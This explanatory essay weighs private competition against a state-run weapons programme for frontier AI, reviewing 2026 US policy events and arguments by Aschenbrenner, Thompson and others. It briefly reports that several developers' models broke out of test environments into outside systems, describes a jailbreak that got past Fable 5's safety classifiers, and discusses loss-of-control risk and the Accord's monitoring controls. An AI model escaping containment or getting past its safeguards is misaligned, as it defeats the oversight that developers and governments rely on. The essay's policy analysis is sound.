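# Should frontier AI be built by competing private companies or run like a weapons programme?

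## Private AI companies, weapons programmes and what lies between

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, a few rival companies do that work, mostly with private money. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as explicitly aiming to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks. Two terms for this goal recur in the debate. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that roughly matches the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.

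The companies themselves describe what they are building as dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has proposed international coordination modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The United States developed the atomic bomb through a weapons programme rather than leaving it to competing firms. The state funded and directed the work, kept it secret and kept the result for itself. The dispute is over whether frontier AI should be developed the same way, in the open market, or under some arrangement in between.

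### Who builds frontier AI, and who pays

*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) put Anthropic in the lead, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Axios added that the lead might not last, because Google was planning to raise $80 billion to expand. China's leading AI developers are also private or partly private firms.

Private AI companies get their money from investors, larger technology firms and customers. The mix is easiest to see at Anthropic, because it has just had to publish its accounts.

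Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion, set in June. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

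Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic. They also rent it chips, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The phrase "competing private companies" is therefore slightly loose, because some of the competitors partly own and supply others.

Customers pay most of the running costs. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The operating loss of $567 million was smaller than a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' gifts to charity, so revenue would have roughly covered costs without it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still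 had $131 billion of it. Investors are mainly backing the company's future plans, which include about $895 billion in promised spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

A developer pays to reserve chips and data centres and to train a model before it can release the model and charge for its use. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a company recovers a significant part of this cost in the few months after release, while the model is still among the best available. After that, rivals offer similar quality and profit margins shrink. Ball gives no figures, but price data are consistent with his argument. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $100 when a model comes out costs $53 three months later and about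 $8 after a year. The developer's running costs also fall, which offsets some of the drop in price, but the developer has already spent the money on training.

It is less clear how much financial pressure this puts on the companies today. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or some 3.5% of the total. Open models may be a bigger threat. Their developers publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two such models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic's fortune. They also describe a widespread fear that cheap open models will eliminate the leading companies' profit margins. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic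 plans to respond by getting AI to improve AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

State control costs the companies money in two ways. Ball, objecting to government limits on the release of new models, points out that every week of delay comes out of the short period in which a model makes money. Limits on who may buy do more damage, and Ball argues that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies on a government list.

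### The parts of a weapons programme

A weapons programme has at least six parts: public funding, state direction, a legal monopoly, secrecy and staff vetting, control of key materials, and the state as sole user. Governments have adopted each of these without adopting all six.

Public funding without government direction is common. The US government pays for a great deal of academic medical research, and the researchers publish their results for anyone to use. Direction without funding is rarer, but in mid-2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a privately funded frontier model.

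Under a legal monopoly, the law forbids anyone else to do the work. The US Postal Service has one over ordinary letters, and there is no secrecy about how it delivers them. A monopoly can also be partly undone. Congress reserved ownership of fissile material to the federal government in 1946, but in 1954 it allowed private companies to run nuclear reactors under licence.

Secrecy and vetting are routine at publicly traded arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin. A company can also choose to restrict access to its own technology. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too useful to hackers for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

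The nearest AI equivalents of a bomb's key materials, enriched uranium and plutonium, are advanced chips and model weights. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China while leaving American companies free to buy them for any purpose, so controlling key materials does not require a state project either. Nor does making the state the sole user, since General Dynamics and Huntington Ingalls, both publicly traded companies, build nuclear submarines only for the US Navy.

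A government can adopt some parts of a weapons programme without the others, but one part can still affect another. If the state became the sole user of frontier AI, companies would lose the customers who now pay Anthropic alone $17 billion a quarter, and either taxpayers would make up the difference or the work would shrink. Vetting a company's staff has no such effect. A government that wants some of the protection of a weapons programme can therefore choose measures that preserve the private market or measures that replace it, though replacing it would cost far more.

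### Degrees of state control

The Cairo Review places seizing a company at the far end of a continuum of government control. It expects Washington first to seek visibility into what the companies are doing, then to set conditions on what they may release, and then to integrate their work with defence and intelligence. A takeover becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis intervenes. The continuum can be divided more finely into eight degrees, ordered roughly by how much a company gives up.

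1. Voluntary testing. Companies let government staff examine a model before release, and may refuse. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day arrangement of this kind.
2. Mandatory reporting. Developers must disclose such things as safety-test results, incidents and large computing clusters. President Biden imposed a version in 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.
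3. Licensing. A developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models. The June 2026 order contains no such requirement.
4. Priority orders. The government goes to the front of the queue, and a company must serve it before other customers.
5. Equity stakes. The state acquires some of a company's shares. The Trump administration has done this with the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in doing it with AI companies.
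6. Defence-contractor status. The company keeps its private owners, but its staff hold security clearances, it does classified work, and it depends on the government for contracts and permissions.
7. A merged project. The state brings several companies' researchers, chips and models into a single national effort under its direction. This is a state-run project, whoever formally employs the staff.
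8. Full ownership. The state takes over the company itself, which is nationalisation in the strict sense.

The last of these would be expensive. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the US government may take almost any private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". In Porcaro's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, and the government pays $200 million for all of them. The same calculation for Anthropic at its offer price gives $1.5 trillion, although Porcaro suspects that the government might be able to pay much less.

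This ranking is only approximate. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, and a similar stake in an AI company would give officials far less control than a licensing law. A company can also be at several points in the ranking at once. The government may have more control than the formal rules suggest. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to new models, although the order describes this as voluntary. If companies don't dare refuse the testing, the arrangement is close to licensing.

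Many writers call the middle of this range soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over privately owned AI companies through contracts, orders, reviews and access rules. According to the Cairo Review, this is already under way in the United States and will most likely lead to something like the defence industry, with private owners, cleared staff, compulsory reporting and government priority in a crisis. The reason it gives is that an outright takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, competition law and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. This forecast assumes that the government stays only moderately alarmed. If officials came to believe that a rival was months from superintelligence, they might see the legal questions as less of an obstacle.

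### Ownership, command and the number of projects

People arguing about nationalisation tend to conflate three questions that have separate answers: who owns the companies, who commands the work, and how many projects there are.

Even within a single firm, an investor can own a large stake without having any control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes several classes of share. One special share, held by a company that the founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no claim on profits. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares with a full economic interest and no vote. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, although Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

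Companies and states can also have serious disputes over command without any change of ownership. Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had one in early 2026 over military use of Anthropic's models. China has gone further in directing AI companies without seizing them. Its government can steer them through model registration, security reviews, the allocation of computing power and party channels, and The Cairo Review argues that these tools give it less reason to seize anything. Seizure might also drive away the engineers who make the companies worth steering. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 that preceded the restriction, which suggests that whoever hosts a model also has some say over it.

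The number of projects is a separate question from who owns them. A state can own several and let them compete, as the United States has done since 1952 with its two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Private firms can also work inside a single state-run project, as the chemical company DuPont did when it built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford.

Separating these questions shows which remedy addresses which complaint. One complaint is that competition causes a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut back on safety because any company that did not would fall behind. This problem depends on how many projects there are and who can slow them down. If a government spent trillions of dollars buying every AI company but left them competing as before, the problem would remain. Another complaint is that unelected executives make decisions of public importance.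 This concerns who is in command, and merging the companies under one of those executives would make it worse.

### Four positions

Supporters of a state-run project want the government to direct a single national effort to build frontier AI, with much of the secrecy of a weapons programme. Supporters of competing private companies want several firms to keep building it with private money and few legal constraints. A third camp would keep the companies private but give the state binding power to inspect their models and to delay or forbid their release. A fourth would stop both companies and governments from developing more capable systems until there is good reason to think it safe to continue.

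Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt, have compared versions of three of these. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high under both today's light regulation and a US national project. In their view, a national project lowers the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors from high to low, because fewer people get hold of the technology, but raises the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. They rate a halt as low on every risk except permanent authoritarian rule, which they rate as medium. These ratings are the judgement of two people with a declared preference, not measurements. Still, defenders of either companies or governments have to answer the claim that changing who builds the technology lowers some risks and raises others but leaves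 the largest, loss of control, in place.

Their comparison does not include private companies under binding state authority. The closest option is light regulation, which they doubt can last because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance.

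## How the US government dealt with AI companies in 2026

At the start of 2026, the US government dealt with frontier AI companies mainly as a customer. President Trump had revoked President Biden's reporting rules a year earlier, and no federal law required developers to ask permission before releasing a model. Over the next eleven months, officials tried to dictate the terms of a military contract, arranged to see new models before the public, forced one model off the market for more than two weeks, and signed a safety pact with six companies. Each time, they relied on existing powers or on the companies' agreement.

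### The dispute over military use

Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses and the armed forces. Its $200 million Pentagon contract dates from July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses: "lethal autonomous warfare" (weapons that attack without a human decision) and "mass surveillance of Americans".

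In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. This wording lets the military use a model for anything the law allows and prevents the supplier from adding its own limits. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept, but it refused on the 26th.

Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic risked losing the contract if it refused. Plushcap's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, a summary of Amodei's reply, records two more serious threats: the Department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it would invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is too risky for the military to rely on, while compulsion implies that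 it is too useful to do without. Losing the contract would have mattered much less, as Anthropic was taking in about $185 million a day by the third quarter.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. In a further statement in March, Anthropic said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that it had no role in them.

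Within a few hours on 27 February, Trump announced that all federal systems would drop Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, and news broke of a deal between the Pentagon and OpenAI. According to Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, even OpenAI later called that deal confusing. With another supplier available, the Pentagon had less reason to compel Anthropic and chose to exclude it instead.

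Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The Department demanded the power to decide how it used Anthropic's technology, as the state does in a weapons programme. But it had no say in what Anthropic built and did not stop the company selling to anyone else. The outcome was nearly the opposite of a weapons programme, because the military cut itself off from one of the country's most capable developers.

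### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Department had acted under two laws. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the case in San Francisco concerns a military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, concerns 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

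Anthropic has won in court in San Francisco but lost in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's procurement-law designation of the company as a supply chain risk, in a ruling that criticised the Pentagon, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August, the San Francisco court found that designation unlawful. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

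The Washington judges declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered it. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, they said the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict outweighed a limited financial risk to one company. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a national-security risk of the kind the law covers.

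On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

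The exclusion therefore stands for now, but it is narrow. Defence contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon work, though they can still use it for other customers. Investors still took part in Anthropic's record share sale in November despite the label.

### Mythos and the June executive order

During the legal dispute over who could use Claude for war, Anthropic chose to restrict access to its most capable models. It had already withheld an early version of Mythos from general release, and in June it gave the successor, Mythos 5, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

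A weapons programme restricts dangerous products to vetted users. In this case a private company did so, judging the danger and choosing the users itself, and most of those users were other private organisations.

The government wanted early access to such models, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials test theirs before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. By May, Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

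An executive order was meant to formalise this. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. On 2 June he privately signed a version that BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes as scaled back.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Within the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before a release. Latham & Watkins (2026) give the deadline as 1 August. Companies that take part may have to allow for up to 30 days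 of government access when they plan a launch, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

At the rate Roodman estimates, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by about a fifth in a month. A developer that volunteers for the full thirty days therefore bears a loss that a rival can avoid by declining.

Classified testing by an intelligence agency has some of the secrecy of a weapons programme, but the order stops well short of state direction. It expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out. Ten days after the order, the government used a different power to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

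### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so only the Glasswing partners received it.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive requiring it to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

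The Commerce Department imposed the controls after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, which part-owns Anthropic and competes with it, would not discuss its conversations with the government. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

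Anthropic disputes this. It says the technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. It reports that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders can check it by testing the rival models, whereas the government's initial evidence to the company was verbal.

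The two sides settled the matter in under three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

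The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued existing work. But they were only partly voluntary, because Anthropic made them while its best product was off the market.

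The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It did so without issuing a public order.

This episode resembled a weapons programme more than any other that year. The government treated a model as a controlled material, restricted access to it by nationality (even for the engineers who had built it), approved a list of users and influenced a change to the product's design. If the controls had lasted, Anthropic would have had to bar its foreign staff from its best models. But the government bore none of the cost and claimed no monopoly, and once it was satisfied, it let the company resume selling Fable 5 worldwide.

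Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this directive did not meet that standard. It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied the same rule to every developer, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

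### Equity stakes

Trump was interested in taking shares in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly proposed a 5% government stake. At OpenAI's November valuation, that stake would be worth about $62.5 billion.

A stake like this would do little to bring about a weapons programme, though it looks like a step towards state ownership. If the government bought newly issued shares, its money would help pay for the work. If it bought shares from existing investors or received them as a gift, the company would get no new funds. Either way, 5% of the shares would not normally let officials decide what to build or whom to sell to. The stake would give the Treasury a share of any profits, and so a financial reason to want the company to grow, which could conflict with a duty to hold back its products.

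### The Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer several developers disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and reached computer systems outside them. Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so despite its name the Accord is not limited to AI that far exceeds human ability.

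Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
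- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The reports therefore go to the company's own directors. None of the four layers gives the government a right to see them, or to stop a training run or a release because of them. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though it raises the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that people understood it differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

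The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

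Faisal also notes that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. An intelligence chief setting a timetable for the whole industry suggests a national security programme, but the Accord itself is closer to corporate governance, with auditors whom the companies choose and pay. The government contributes no money, commands no one and keeps nothing for itself. Still, the Accord's controls apply earlier in development than the June order's, while a model is still in training.

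### How far companies still work without state coordination

American companies still build frontier AI without government coordination. No official decides which models they train, how large those models are, or how researchers and chips are divided among the companies. Several firms spend heavily on building similar models, a duplication that a single national effort would presumably avoid.

The description no longer fits the release of new models. The large developers now expect officials to test their most capable systems before release. The Fable 5 case showed that the government can take a model off the market within hours, and that the company may have to negotiate to get it back on.

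The government was poorly coordinated. From late April, Anthropic worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, White House offices and national security agencies on the approach behind the June order. In the same weeks, the Department of War was defending in court its finding that Anthropic's models were a risk to national security. One department relied on procurement law and another on export controls, neither of which sets a standard for when an AI model is safe enough to release. Unless Congress passes one of the bills before it, a company preparing a new model for 2027 will have no statute setting out which department might object or what would satisfy that department.

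## The case for a state-run project

The measures of 2026 left private companies in charge of building frontier AI. Supporters of a state-run project think the government should go much further. Some argue on national security grounds that a government has to control AI if it is about to decide wars. Others argue that the public should own the models, because companies built them from other people's work and the results will affect everyone's livelihood. Both camps talk of nationalisation, but they have different institutions in mind.

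### Aschenbrenner's argument from national security

The best-known national-security case for a state-run project is *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in his series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence will arrive by about 2030, that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that most of the existing US arsenal will soon be obsolete. Someone who expects AI to be an important but ordinary technology has no reason to accept the rest of his argument. From these assumptions, he argues for a government project on the basis of four premises.

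The argument depends most on its premise about espionage. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its model weights. A proper defence would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. Aschenbrenner thinks the need for such security is almost enough on its own to require a government project.

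The threat of espionage supports using private contractors with security-cleared staff at least as well as it supports a single state-run project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government assistance. But a government can assist a company without running it. It already vets the staff of privately owned arms manufacturers, and it could guard a private data centre.

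Aschenbrenner also worries about the chain of command. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the cooperation of company staff, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries. By contrast, he says, AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, only for him to return within days. The United States also doesn't rely on a balance between companies with their own arsenals to keep nuclear weapons in check. The argument assumes that the existing checks on the state would still restrain a president who had superintelligence, which opponents of a state project doubt.

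People would also have to make safety decisions quickly. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which AI systems automate AI research and the situation changes every week. Tests of whether the newest system is under control give ambiguous results, so it might be wise to delay the next training run by three months. At the same time, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Regulation relies on standards and procedures that take years to write, and Aschenbrenner thinks a decision like this is closer to fighting a war. He isn't confident that a government would handle it well, but he thinks startups would handle it worse.

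The last premise is that a single project could use part of its lead to be cautious. Suppose three American companies are a month apart and the nearest Chinese developer is six months behind the leader. The leading company can pause for one month before an American rival overtakes it, while a merged project could pause for six. This is the best reason for having one project rather than several well-guarded ones, but it depends on the size of the lead. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August 2026, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, that open and Chinese models were only a few months behind the leading companies. Aschenbrenner's three-month delay might use up that entire lead. Better security and pooled chips could lengthen it, as Aschenbrenner expects, though a hurried merger might shorten it first.

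The project Aschenbrenner describes could be a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, modelled on the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and need not involve a change of ownership. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress as a whole knew nothing of the wartime atomic bomb project. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence programmes.

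Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, private companies would return to civilian uses once the danger had passed. Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the same technology for the 707 airliner. But Boeing could sell airliners while it was still making bombers, and Aschenbrenner gives no test for deciding when the danger has passed.

Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund focused on AI, so he has a financial interest in how governments treat the industry. It isn't obvious whether he would gain or lose from a state-run project. Trillions in public spending would enrich the makers of chips and power equipment, while a forced merger could hurt shareholders in the companies that build the models.

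### The forecast and the recommendation

Aschenbrenner calls the main claim of *The Project* "not normative, but descriptive", though much of the essay reads like a recommendation. He predicts that the government will take over, whether or not this turns out well, because it will not leave such a powerful technology to startups. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He then argues that if a project is inevitable, it had better start early, while there is still time to fix security and build a working organisation. Whether his forecast is right is a separate question from whether a government project would be good.

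As of December 2026, the technical half of the forecast has held up fairly well. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems, and a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. Mythos 5's hacking skill and the break-ins that several developers' models carried out over the summer come close to such demonstrations. One Thousand Means, a left-leaning AI policy newsletter, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe calling such models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

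The political half has not happened so far. The leading companies have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions, and no national research team has moved to a secure site. Anthropic sold shares to the public the month before, which would be odd if it were about to be absorbed into a defence project. Altman said in March that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

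The forecast has two years left, and its wording is broad. "Some form" of project could mean a merged laboratory under military guard or companies that "voluntarily" accept closer supervision. The Accord of September 2026 already looks a little like the latter. If a somewhat stricter Accord would count, the forecast is likely to come true, but we learn little from it about who will build superintelligence. If the project must be a single research team under government direction, it has not begun.

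### The Commission's race to AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. This was the top recommendation of the Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. According to MeriTalk, the executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the work a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

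The plan is a modest one for organising the work, despite the comparison with the atomic bomb. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo also relied on contracts with industry. The plan doesn't require the companies to merge or forbid them to sell the same models to others.

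The Commission also gives a different reason for the project. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to allow time for safety work, whereas Kuiken wanted the United States to be the "first mover". When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer addresses which government should have a controllable AGI, but not the danger that nobody can control it.

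Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that China was "racing towards AGI". Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military and would be well placed to win contracts from a state-run project. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a different account of China's aims, telling a House committee in April that its policymakers wanted to put AI to use rather than to build AGI. If so, the United States would be racing towards a goal that the Chinese government has not set, although a Chinese company could still reach it.

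The idea soon lost its place as the Commission's top recommendation. In 2025 that was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### AI companies as rivals to the state

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 produced a more basic argument about power within the United States, which would apply even if China did not exist. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, set it out in *Anthropic and Alignment*.

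Thompson begins with Dario Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and takes the comparison literally. The United States could bomb Iran but can't safely bomb North Korea, because it has nuclear weapons. If AI gives its owner power on that scale, a company that builds it and also sets terms for the military is creating a power base that could rival the American state. Thompson argues that no state would tolerate this, so either Anthropic leaves the final decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

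This is more a claim about what states will do than about what they should do. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argues on democratic grounds that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. Thompson agrees, but says his own argument does not depend on any belief in American democracy, since an autocracy would behave the same way. If Thompson is right, companies have a reason to submit, but it does not follow that submitting would make anyone safer.

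Thompson's argument does not lead to a state-run project either. He would prefer Anthropic to stay private, keep building and give up only its veto over how its models are used. He also favours open models, because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to tightly restrict access to the best models.

Neither of Thompson's two options has happened since. Anthropic refused to submit, and the government excluded it from military work but did not destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson said that current models were not yet powerful enough to rival the US military, so his prediction may not have been tested. But it is hard to say in advance what would test it.

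Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei, extends the argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. A state needs a monopoly on force, because a state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannon. Amodei and others in the industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so a company that demands full control of it is asking for something like a private nuclear arsenal.

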